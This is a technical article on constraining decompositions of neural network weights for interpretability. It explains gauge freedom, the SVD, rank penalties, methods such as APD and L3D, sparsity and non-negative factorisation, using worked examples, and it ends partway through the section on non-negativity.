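# Low-rank, symmetry, non-negativity and sparsity constraints in decompositions of neural network weights

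## Factorising a network's weights, and why the answer is not unique

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector x, whose entries are called activations, by a weight matrix W. The product Wx becomes the input to the next layer, usually after a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A language model has many such matrices, the larger ones with millions of entries, and a single entry is rarely meaningful on its own. Weight decomposition, or factorisation, rewrites W as a sum of simpler pieces in the hope that people can understand each piece separately.

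A weight matrix can be written exactly as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, so finding meaningful pieces requires further constraints. Researchers have mostly required the pieces to be low-rank, non-negative, symmetric or sparse.

### Why study weights as well as activations

Most interpretability work looks at activations. Its standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Voss and colleagues argue in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) for looking at the weights too. They compare understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, in which the weights are the instructions and the neurons are roughly the registers that hold values while the program runs. By this analogy, recording activations is like watching the registers during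 a chosen set of runs, and a different set might show something else.

An activation dictionary lists the features in a layer, which are the properties of the input that the network represents or computes with. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues point out in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that such a dictionary does not explain how the network formed these features or what they do later in the network. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises doubts about how far these dictionaries depend on their data and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object to methods that replace a layer with a simpler learned function. The replacement has a different mathematical form from the layer, so a researcher who understands it still does not know which weights to edit and has little basis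 for predicting what the network will do on other data.

A weight matrix is defined for every possible input direction, but the network encounters only some of them in practice, and the weights alone don't show which. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) factorises a matrix from the small language model GPT-2 under a limit on non-zero entries, once from the weights alone and once using sample activations to mark the input directions that matter. With a quarter as many non-zero entries as the original matrix W, the weights-only version was closer to W (a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415), but under tight budgets the version with sample activations did less harm to the model's predictions. Many methods for decomposing weights therefore use data to determine which errors in the weights matter.

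### Components, rank and the singular value decomposition

The basic piece is a rank-one component, the product uvᵀ of a column vector and a row vector. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u(i)v(j). A decomposition writes

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Given an input x, component c computes the number v_cᵀx, which measures how strongly x points along v_c, and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. This makes v_c the component's read vector and u_c its write vector. Suppose v_c were the direction in which a network represents that a text is in French, and u_c a direction that makes French words more likely to come next. The component would then be a rule that a person can state. Whatever the input, the component can write only along u_c.

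The rank of W is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it exactly. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates this with a simplified version of Charles Spearman's early research on intelligence. If a student's score on a test is the student's verbal ability times the test's verbal weight, plus the same product for quantitative ability, the table of scores has rank at most two, however many students and tests it covers.

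The best-known way to find such pieces is the singular value decomposition (SVD), W = Σ_j σ_j u_j v_jᵀ. The write vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the read vectors. The singular values σ_j are ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest matrix to W of rank k or less. When the singular values are distinct and non-zero, the terms of the SVD are unique, but only because the vectors are required to be perpendicular. A trained network need not compute things along perpendicular directions, so the SVD's terms may not match the components it actually uses.

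### Gauge freedom

Put the write vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read vectors as the columns of V. A sum of k components is then the product UVᵀ. Now take any invertible k × k matrix R. Since RR⁻¹ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

UVᵀ = U(RR⁻¹)Vᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ).

The right-hand side is another sum of k components. Its write vectors, the columns of UR, are mixtures of the old write vectors, and its read vectors, the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ, are mixtures of the old read vectors. The two changes cancel exactly, so the layer computes the same function as before. This freedom to choose R is called gauge freedom. When k equals the rank of W, any exact factorisation with k components can be turned into any other by some choice of R.

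Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) calls it the "rotation problem". *Matrix Factorizations Based on Induced Norms* (2015) calls it "factor indeterminacy" and states that a decomposition is unique up to proportionality if and only if the matrix has rank one. In Spearman's case, the same table of scores has a second exact factorisation in which the students' verbal abilities are different. The table determines the number of abilities but not how much of each a given student has.

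Some choices of R are harmless because they leave every product u_c v_cᵀ unchanged, such as one that only reorders the components, or one that doubles a write vector and halves its read vector. The problem comes from choices of R that mix components, which change these products.

The smallest case is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. The obvious decomposition has one component that copies the first input and one that copies the second. But take R to be a rotation by an angle θ, with columns r₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and r₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ). The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so

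I = RRᵀ = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ

for every θ. At 45 degrees all four entries of the first component are ½, while the second has ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it. The first measures the sum of the two inputs and the second measures their difference, the off-diagonal entries cancel in the addition, and the result is the identity again. The SVD cannot break the tie. Both singular values equal 1, the uniqueness theorem does not apply, and any perpendicular pair of directions is a valid SVD. Nor do the directions have to be perpendicular. The write vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) with the read vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) also give the identity exactly. Exact reconstruction therefore cannot say which pair of directions is the right one, if there is a right one.

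Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested a version of this case by inserting an identity matrix into the hidden layer of a toy network. If every input uses all of such a matrix, only the sum of its rank-one pieces can reasonably be called a mechanism. Their method therefore treats rank-one pieces as subcomponents, which a later step groups into larger components.

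### Superposition and bilinear layers

Two further ideas change what one can require of a decomposition. The first is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose five features share a two-dimensional layer, each pointing to one corner of a pentagon. If few of them occur together, the overlap is tolerable, and a later nonlinear function can remove much of the interference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network of this type as a test because researchers know in advance which features it has to store.

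An SVD is of little use here because a matrix with a two-dimensional input has rank at most two, so the SVD gives at most two components for the five features. Both the 2025 method of Bushnaq and colleagues and its 2026 successor therefore allow more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The extra components also allow more ways to factorise the same matrix. For example, the 2 × 2 identity can be written with two components, but it also equals two-fifths of the sum of p_k p_kᵀ over the five unit vectors p_k that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Adding three all-zero components to the two-component version and applying a suitable 5 × 5 matrix R gives this five-component version.

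The second idea is the bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element: g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx). If a_i and b_i are the i-th rows of A and B, written as columns, then output i is

(a_iᵀx)(b_iᵀx) = xᵀ(a_i b_iᵀ)x.

This is a quadratic form, xᵀQx, where Q holds the weight given to each pair of input coordinates. Stacking the matrices Q for all the outputs gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, whose entries are a_i(j)b_i(k). The tensor describes the layer completely, with no further nonlinear function, so Pearce and colleagues can analyse such layers from the weights alone. In their language-modelling comparison, bilinear layers reached equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data.

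Even before a bilinear layer is factorised, different matrices Q can give the same function xᵀQx. For example, x₁x₂ corresponds to a Q with a single 1 in the upper right corner, to one with ½ in both off-diagonal corners, and to many others. Because x appears on both sides of Q, only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, and we can choose the symmetric version without changing the function. Tensors have unique decompositions under milder conditions than matrices do.

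### What a constraint does to the permitted R

A constraint on the components forbids some choices of R. The table compares the effects of different constraints when the weight matrix is the identity. It starts from the decomposition that copies each input separately, and ignores reordering and rescaling of the components.

| Constraint | Exact two-component decompositions of the 2 × 2 identity that it allows or prefers |
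|---|---|
| Low rank | All of them, if the limit is two components. With a limit of one there is no exact decomposition, and every direction gives an equally good approximation |
| Symmetry (read and write vectors parallel) | Any two perpendicular directions |
| Non-negativity | Only the two coordinate axes |
| Sparse connections (as few non-zero entries as possible) | Only the two coordinate axes |
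| Sparse use (as few components as possible for each input) | The two directions along which the inputs lie, if each input lies along one of them |

Suppose the inputs to this layer always lie along one of the two diagonals, so that the two numbers in each input are either equal or opposite. The decomposition at 45 degrees then needs only one component for each input, while the decomposition along the coordinate axes needs both. However, the read and write vectors have four non-zero entries in total for the axes and eight for the diagonals. Both decompositions reconstruct the matrix exactly, so the choice between them depends on which of two reasonable constraints we impose, few active components per input or few non-zero entries in the vectors.

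A constraint that favours the coordinate axes has a basis in the network's computation if a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately just before or after the matrix. Otherwise, the constraint favours those axes only because the matrix happens to be written in those coordinates.

Sometimes a constraint removes all the ambiguity that matters. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove such a result for activations, not weights. Given enough neurons, the networks in their theory recover the variables behind the data only up to an arbitrary linear map. In one of their two settings, with exactly as many neurons as variables, non-negative activations and a preference for small ones narrow that map to a reordering and a rescaling. Their proof also needs assumptions about how the data arose. Constraints often remove less ambiguity than this. *Sparsity Induced Identifiability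 in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (2026) covers the harder problem of splitting a matrix into three factors. It examines which properties of the factors sparsity makes recoverable, without assuming that the factors can be recovered in full.

### Two meanings of sparsity

"Input sparsity" can mean that a component reads from only a few input coordinates, or that a network needs only a few components for any one input. These two properties are largely unrelated.

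The first is sparse connections, where most entries of the read and write vectors are zero. This is a fixed property of the weights, so one can check it without running the network. Yan and colleagues impose it directly with the constraint ‖U‖₀ + ‖V‖₀ ≤ K, where ‖·‖₀ counts non-zero entries and K is the maximum total.

How sparsely a network uses its components depends on the data. The 2025 method of Bushnaq and colleagues gives each component c a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for each input x. The importance is near 0 if ablating the component, wholly or partly, does not change the output for x, where ablating means removing the component or replacing its contribution with a fixed value. The method penalises the sum of |g_c(x)|ᵖ over all components, where p is a positive constant.

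A component that reads only one coordinate has very sparse connections, but if that coordinate matters in every input, the component is used on every input. Conversely, a component whose read vector has no zeros might matter for only one input in a million. A non-zero v_cᵀx also does not mean the component is needed. A dense read vector gives a non-zero value for almost any input, but deleting the component may change nothing, because a later nonlinear function would have removed its contribution.

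### Three kinds of object

The evidence on these constraints comes from three kinds of experiment, and a result from one may not hold in the others.

Some researchers decompose the weights of a trained model without changing the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in 2026 for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse factors, and did the same for single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers doing this work always have to consider fidelity, which is how closely the network behaves as before when the decomposition replaces the original weights.

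Others build the constraint into the model from the start. Examples are the bilinear layer and the weight-sparse transformer, which is a language model trained with most of its weights forced to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats the remaining weights as the units to explain, with no decomposition step. This avoids any mismatch between the explanation and the model, but the model is not the dense one that people would otherwise have trained. It also needs much more computation. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of similar ability.

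The third kind is easy to mistake for weight decomposition. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, fit a dictionary to a language model's activations, with each entry a quadratic form, and then study the dictionary's weights. They can read the shape of each entry off its coefficients without any data. But these weights belong to the autoencoder, which learned them from activations, so they still depend on the data used in training. Such results are evidence about how a constraint shapes a dictionary, and only indirectly about the language model's weights.

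### The question a target metric leaves open

Every constraint directly optimises some quantity, its target metric, and any constraint that works will improve that metric. For example, a penalty on non-zero entries produces components with fewer non-zero entries, which is not in itself a discovery about the network.

Yan and colleagues compared their sparse factors of one GPT-2 Small matrix with two exact but dense factorisations, one from the SVD and one from a random orthogonal matrix. The two dense factorisations are an example of gauge freedom in a real network, since both give exactly the same matrix. For each of the three versions, Yan and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve the model's behaviour on a task, measuring size by the number of non-zero entries in the set's read and write vectors. Both dense versions needed more non-zero entries than the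 sparse one. They conclude that the sets are small because the factors are sparse, not simply because the matrix was factorised.

The sparse version did better on a count that its own constraint limits, while each dense component was counted at the full length of its vectors. The experiment still provides some evidence, because the sparse version could have needed enough extra components to cancel the saving. But it does not show that a person who studies the sparse components understands the task any better than one who studies the dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* raises the general concern that a learned decomposition may reflect the optimisation pressure of its own objective rather than the model's computation.

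Evidence that a constraint has also helped understanding must come from something the constraint did not optimise. One candidate is recovering a planted mechanism, a computation known in advance because someone built or trained the test network to contain it. Another is using the components to predict correctly what the network will do after an edit that was not used in the fitting.

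## Low rank: limiting how much one component can do

A limit on rank can apply to the whole decomposition or to each component. Limiting the total rank means that a few components together have to reproduce the matrix. Limiting each component's rank keeps the components simple but allows any number of them, including more than the matrix has dimensions. These constraints can favour very different decompositions. In the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, the total rank is at most two, yet a good list of the mechanisms may contain five rank-one components.

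### Limiting the total rank

The fact that cutting off the SVD gives the best approximation of a given rank is the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936. Let W have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let W_k be the sum of the first k terms of its SVD. Then for every matrix B of rank k or less,

‖W − B‖² ≥ ‖W − W_k‖² = σ²_{k+1} + σ²_{k+2} + …,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If σ_k is larger than σ_{k+1}, no other matrix of rank k or less does as well as W_k.

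The theorem is about the sum and not the individual terms, and a small example shows how far the terms can be from a network's mechanisms. Suppose a layer contains two planted mechanisms of equal strength. One reads and writes along a = (1, 0), the other along b = (1, 1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away. The layer's weight matrix is

W = aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]].

This matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its SVD is the same as its eigendecomposition. The eigenvalues are 1.707 and 0.293, the roots of λ² − 2λ + 0.5 = 0. The eigenvector for the larger one lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two mechanisms, and the other lies at 112.5 degrees.

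The top component holds 1.707²/(1.707² + 0.293²), or 97%, of the squared norm. For the input (1, 0), the full matrix gives (1.5, 0.5) and the top component alone gives (1.46, 0.60). By the theorem, no rank-one matrix approximates the layer better under the usual measure of error. But the top component matches neither mechanism. Ablating it damages both mechanisms badly, and ablating the other component leaves both almost intact, so a researcher could not remove one mechanism and keep the other by deleting a term of the SVD.

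Unequal strengths help recover only the stronger mechanism. If the first mechanism is s times as strong as the second, the angle θ between the top component and the first mechanism satisfies tan 2θ = 1/s. At s = 10, θ is 2.9 degrees, which is small enough for most purposes. But the second component must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is 48 degrees from the second mechanism.

In this example, a rank limit of one gives a single wrong answer. Allowing a total rank of two doesn't solve the problem either. The planted pair is then an exact decomposition, but so are the SVD pair and every other pair that gauge freedom permits.

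### Measuring importance across the whole network

Another weakness of applying the SVD to one layer at a time is that it ignores what later layers do. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and by 1, and the next layer uses only the second result. The SVD of the first layer ranks the first input far above the second, with 99% of the squared norm, even though the first input doesn't affect the network's output.

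Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, fix this for networks they call χ-nets. A χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers with a linear map at each end. Multiplying out its layers gives one large tensor that describes the whole network, which isn't possible for a network with ordinary activation functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their algorithm uses this structure to order the directions in each hidden layer by their effect on the final output. It has three steps:

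1. Orthogonalisation runs from the input to the output. The algorithm flattens each layer into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs, and factors it as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. It keeps Q as the new layer and moves R into the next layer. This is a use of gauge freedom, so the network computes the same function as before.
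2. Diagonalisation runs from the output back to the input. If u is the final linear map, the matrix uᵀu measures how strongly each direction in the last hidden layer affects the output. Combining this matrix with the layer below gives the same measurement one layer down, and so on. The eigenvectors of each such matrix are that layer's new directions, and the eigenvalues rank them.
3. Truncation keeps only the highest-ranked directions in each layer.

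Truncation also has an error bound similar in spirit to Eckart–Young. In a network with L bilinear layers, if each truncation discards at most a fraction ε²/(2^{L+1} − 1) of its matrix's squared norm, the relative error in the whole network's tensor is at most ε. The bound applies to the tensor's entries, not to the network's accuracy.

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-layer classifier for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The network had 256 hidden dimensions and an accuracy of about 85%. Removing about 70% of the dimensions cost no accuracy, and removing about 90% cost little. They also compared the effective number of dimensions that each method found at the four boundaries between the network's successive maps:

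| Boundary, from input to output | SVD of each layer | χ-net algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A constant input that the network uses as a bias partly explains the contrast. This coordinate dominates the layers, and without it the algorithm's figure rises to about 14 at every boundary. That is still much lower than any of the SVD's figures, so each layer looks high-rank even though the network as a whole uses few directions.

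The algorithm is designed to find a low effective dimension, so the other results are more informative. In *Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues point out that the algorithm optimises only for rank but also produced sparse weights, with the first two bilinear layers combining only a few features at a time. Interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of these two layers, so they are close to linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the most important direction for each digit back to the input pixels, where it looked like a typical example of that digit. Decomposing each layer separately hid the near-linear structure that made this possible.

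This evidence comes from one small image model. χ-nets with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than matching networks with ReLUs. The algorithm also has the main limitation of the SVD. Its directions within a layer are perpendicular and can't outnumber the layer's dimensions, so it can't separate overlapping mechanisms, such as those at 0 and 45 degrees.

### Limiting the rank of each component

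A decomposition can limit the rank of each component without requiring perpendicular directions or a small number of pieces. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, starts from this idea. An APD component P_c has a part P_{c,l} in every weight matrix l of the network, so a single component can describe a computation spread over several layers. The components must add up to the network's weights, only a few should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple.

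Braun and colleagues define simplicity as low rank, added up over the matrices that a component spans. Rank only takes whole values, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. They replace it with a smooth penalty based on the Schatten p-norm,

Σ_l Σ_m (λ_{c,l,m})ᵖ,

where λ_{c,l,m} is the m-th singular value of P_{c,l} and p is a positive number no greater than 1. For each input, only the components in use contribute to the penalty.

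A small p favours low rank. For example, a matrix with singular values √2 and 0 has the same squared norm as one with singular values 1 and 1, so p = 2 gives them the same penalty, 2. With p = 1 the penalties are 1.41 and 2, and with p = ½ they are 1.19 and 2. As p approaches 0, the penalties approach the ranks, 1 and 2. The effect during training depends on the slope of the penalty, pλᵖ⁻¹. When p is below 1, the slope becomes steeper as a singular value shrinks, which pushes small values all the way to zero. At p = 1 the slope is constant. At p = 2 it decreases as the value shrinks, so small values tend to remain above zero.

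The penalty makes components simple, but it doesn't reliably find the right ones. In the example with mechanisms at 0 and 45 degrees, all four candidate components have rank one. With p = ½ and both components in use, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the planted pair and √1.707 + √0.293 = 1.85 for the SVD pair. Minimizing the penalty alone would therefore select the wrong pair. At p = 1, the two penalties are equal.

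The inputs can reverse this preference. Suppose every input lies along either (0, 1) or (1, −1). The first is perpendicular to a and the second is perpendicular to b, so each input needs only one of the planted components, for a penalty of 1. Every input needs both SVD components, for a penalty of 1.85. APD encourages sparse use of components. It estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output.

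### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks with planted mechanisms, including the toy model of superposition, which reconstructs its input features from fewer dimensions. Its planted mechanism for feature c is a rank-one matrix that contains column c of W and zeros everywhere else. They used two versions, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten dimensions. The average cosine similarity between the true columns and the closest recovered ones was 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger (1 means identical directions). The recovered columns were too short, at 89% and 94% of the true length. Braun and colleagues suspect that the rank penalty conflicted with the need to match the output.

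Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. APD could use up to 130 components and found one for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then switched off half of the components at a time. The error stayed small on average when they left on the components for the active inputs, and grew large when they did not. Some components also contained part of a second function, so switching them off damaged both. Such components were more common in a version of the network that spread its 50 neurons over two layers.

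The result depended on how many components APD could use at once. When Braun and colleagues set this to an average of 1.28 per input, APD spread some functions over several components. Lowering the average to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components then contained two complete functions. In the two-layer network, replacing the penalty with a strict limit of rank one in each matrix almost removed both problems, because a rank-one matrix cannot hold two complete functions. However, a strict limit suits this network particularly well because each of its functions has one input and one output, and so needs only a rank-one piece in each matrix.

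APD was also hard to use. Small changes to its settings often stopped it from finding the right components. The five-feature network needed a different way of computing the importance of components, which didn't help elsewhere. For a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, Braun and colleagues chose the result they present from many runs, and it still had some weights in the wrong component. They had fewer of these problems with larger toy networks. A more basic difficulty is that adding up ranks over matrices penalises a computation more if the network spreads it over several layers, so the measure of simplicity depends partly on the architecture.

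The other obstacle was memory, since each APD component can take as much as the entire network. Bushnaq and colleagues considered this wasteful if most components have low rank and sit in a few layers. Their 2025 method, covered under sparse use below, therefore requires each piece to have rank one and belong to a single matrix.

### Low-rank components fitted to gradients

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) also uses low-rank components, but fits them to gradients instead of weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) first run the network on an input and measure the difference D between its output and the output for another, randomly chosen input. They then compute the gradient of D with respect to all the weights. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the first output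 towards or away from the second. Weights that play no part in processing the input have a gradient of zero.

L3D looks for a set of directions in weight space from which it can rebuild each of these gradients using only a few directions at a time:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D.

Here V_in turns the gradient into one number per component, Λ keeps the largest of these numbers (the top tenth across a batch of inputs) and sets the rest to zero, and V_out turns the result back into a gradient. The columns of V_out are the components. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, note that L3D differs from APD, which reconstructs the weights themselves. L3D's components are directions in which the weights can usefully change. They don't have to add up to W, and their length and sign are arbitrary, so L3D isn't a weight decomposition in the strict sense.

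Chrisman and colleagues limit each component's rank with a Tucker decomposition. For a matrix, each component has the form AGBᵀ, where G is a small core matrix and A and B connect it to the full set of outputs and inputs. A 1 × 1 core gives a rank-one component, and an r × r core allows any rank up to r. The researcher sets this maximum in advance, and no penalty pushes the rank below it.

On the toy model of superposition with five features, L3D found five rank-one components that were nearly parallel to the true ones, with a gradient reconstruction error of 19%. The error was 6.4% on a network that passed ten inputs through five hidden units to compute ten weighted sums, and Chrisman and colleagues could read the weights of the sums off the components with good accuracy (r² = 0.92). On a deeper network that squared each of five inputs, the error was 32%, although each component still corresponded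 to a single input. Part of this error came from the settings, which allowed less than one component per input on average.

The most useful test for a constraint on rank used 30 inputs in groups of five. The inputs in each group were always active or inactive together, so Chrisman and colleagues expected one rank-five mechanism per group. L3D found the groups, but rank-one components reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five components, so the reconstruction error gave almost no indication of the planted rank.

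The likely reason is that when a layer computes Wx once for each input, the gradient with respect to W has rank one, whatever the mechanism is. This gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A rank-five mechanism only shows up in how these gradients vary from input to input. L3D gives each component a single coefficient per input to capture that variation, so it may not be able to do better than learn one average direction per group.

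Chrisman and colleagues also shifted the weights along one component at a time. In the toy networks, this mostly changed the outputs belonging to that component, even when the shifts were fairly large. Such shifts go beyond the small changes that a gradient describes, so they are better evidence than the reconstruction error.

The results on real models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues fitted 100 components to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, and another 100 to one block of a small image classifier. They set the maximum ranks somewhat arbitrarily, at about a tenth of each dimension. Many of the language model's components looked interpretable, such as one that responded to "Once upon" and affected the prediction of "a". The image classifier's decomposition had a lower reconstruction error (23% against 40%), but many of its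 components were harder to interpret, and 40% were inactive. The comparison is loose because the models are of different kinds, but it gives no reason to treat low error as a sign of interpretable components.

### When a mechanism needs several dimensions

Rank-one components are easy to edit. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) edited a 12-layer language model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual Python abbreviations. They picked two pairs of rank-one components specific to these completions, swapped the write vectors within each pair and adjusted their lengths. The model then completed each phrase with the other abbreviation, as they had predicted, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They had not trained the components for this edit, so its success is good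 evidence that the read and write vectors were meaningful. It is also an easy case, because the model had memorised two short phrases.

Other mechanisms don't fit this form. Suppose a network stores the time of day as the position of a clock's hour hand, and a layer passes this position on. A rank-one component measures only one coordinate of the hand, such as its height, which is the same at 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock, so the layer needs at least two components to pass on the time. Neither component represents a time, and the choice of axes is as arbitrary as it was for the 2 × 2 identity matrix.

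Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions and has an inserted identity matrix. Decomposing the matrix with all five features gave two rank-one pieces that were active on every input. Their own method decomposes only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. When the chosen inputs contained only one feature, the method found a single piece, which copied the direction in which the network stores that feature. When they contained three features, it recovered the full rank-two identity. The apparent rank of the mechanism therefore depended on how many features the chosen inputs contained.

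Only the sum of such pieces has to match the network, so Vigouroux and Sharkey would not expect two runs with different random starting points to find the same pieces. If the runs find different pieces, the method may have divided one mechanism along different axes, in which case the sums should still agree.

The usual remedy is to cluster pieces that are active on the same inputs into single components. Braun and colleagues derive a rule for this from description length, the number of bits needed to specify which components are active on an input and how strongly. With C components, each active one takes log₂C bits to name, plus α bits for each unit of rank. Two rank-one pieces take 2 log₂C + 2α bits separately and log₂C + 2α bits as one component. Merging them saves log₂C bits on each input where both are active, but wastes α bits on each input where only one is.

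Suppose the two pieces are active equally often, and a fraction f of each one's active inputs also needs the other. Under this rule, merging is cheaper if

2α(1 − f) < f log₂C.

With 1,024 components and α = 8, the pieces should merge if f is above about 62%. A very large α leaves nearly everything at rank one, while α = 0 merges the whole network into a single component. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on α, which the researcher chooses.

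Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering step in their 2026 decomposition of a language model but rarely used it, because most of the rank-one pieces were already interpretable. This suggests that rank one is often adequate. However, people usually interpret a piece by looking at the inputs on which it is active, and all the pieces of a multidimensional mechanism may be active on the same inputs. Each piece would then receive a similar, sensible description even if the division were arbitrary. A stronger check would be to mix the pieces of a group with some other matrix R and see whether the new pieces looked equally interpretable. If they did, the group would be the right unit to study.

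Clustering can also make the opposite error and join separate mechanisms that happen to occur together in the data. Restricting components to rank one does not prevent this when the data has too little variety. If v₁ᵀx and v₂ᵀx have constant values a₁ and a₂ on every input in the data, a single component with the write vector a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ can replace both components. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer language model of Bushnaq and colleagues using only the numpy and pandas phrases, they found 77 active components. The full decomposition of the same model used at least 1,708 on those inputs, and they attribute the difference to this kind of merging.

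## Non-negativity: components that can only add

Limiting rank doesn't restrict signs, so one component can add a large amount to an output while another subtracts most of it. In the 45-degree decomposition of the identity matrix, for example, the off-diagonal entries of the two components cancel, so either component read alone shows an effect that the layer doesn't have. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) prevents such cancellation by forbidding negative entries.

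### The objective and the multiplicative update

Suppose for now that W itself has no negative entries. NMF fixes a number of components k and looks for the matrices U and V, with k columns each, that minimise

‖W − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where the inequalities apply to every entry. Without them, the SVD would solve the problem. With them there is no general formula, and the usual algorithm starts from random positive numbers and repeats two updates:

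U ← U ⊙ (WV) / (UVᵀV), V ← V ⊙ (WᵀU) / (VUᵀU).

The multiplication ⊙ and the division both work entry by entry. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to U is UVᵀV − WV, so increasing an entry of U reduces the error where WV is larger than UVᵀV. The ratio in the first update is above 1 there, so the entry grows. Where WV is smaller, the entry shrinks. Multiplying by a non-negative number can't make a positive entry negative, so the constraint holds automatically. The error never rises from one step to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

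### Why forbidding cancellation tends to give parts

A non-negative factorisation approximates each entry of W by a sum of non-negative terms, W(i,j) ≈ Σ_c u_c(i)v_c(j). If the factorisation is exact, no term can exceed the entry it contributes to, so every component is zero wherever W is zero.

If all the entries of W are positive, the top component of its SVD is positive everywhere and resembles an overall average. The remaining singular vectors must be perpendicular to the top ones, so they contain both positive and negative entries and act as corrections. NMF can't subtract to correct an overshoot, so it has to build the matrix from pieces that are all present in it. For photographs of faces, these pieces can be eyes and noses. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, credit Lee and Seung with showing in 1999 that non-negativity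 encourages such additive, parts-based representations.

This is only a tendency, and it depends on the zeros in W. In the earlier example with planted mechanisms at 0 and 45 degrees, W has no zeros. Non-negativity excludes the SVD pair, because one of its vectors has a negative entry. It allows the planted pair, but also a pair in which each component writes to a different single output, and a continuous range of other pairs.

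### When the factorisation is unique

If R and R⁻¹ in the gauge freedom (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) must themselves be non-negative, R can only reorder and rescale the components. To see why, suppose column k of R had non-zero entries in two rows, i and j. Every off-diagonal entry of RR⁻¹ is zero and is a sum of non-negative products, so each product must be zero. The entry in row i then forces row k of R⁻¹ to be zero outside column i, and the entry in row j forces it to be zero outside column j. The whole row would be zero, which is impossible for an invertible matrix.

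But NMF only requires UR and R⁻¹Vᵀ to have no negative entries, which is a weaker condition. If all the entries of U and V are positive, any R close enough to the identity satisfies it, so the components can mix a little.

Zeros in the factors can make the factorisation unique. Suppose each component has an input coordinate that no other component reads, a property called separability. For each component, V then has a row with a single non-zero entry, so R⁻¹Vᵀ can be non-negative only if R⁻¹ is. If each component also has an output coordinate that no other component writes to, R must be non-negative as well, and the factorisation is unique up to order and scale. The identity matrix meets both conditions, so non-negativity selects the coordinate axes there. Separability on the input side alone isn't enough. The 2 × 2 example with planted mechanisms has an exact factorisation with V = I and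 U = W, which is separable on the input side, but the planted factorisation is also exact.

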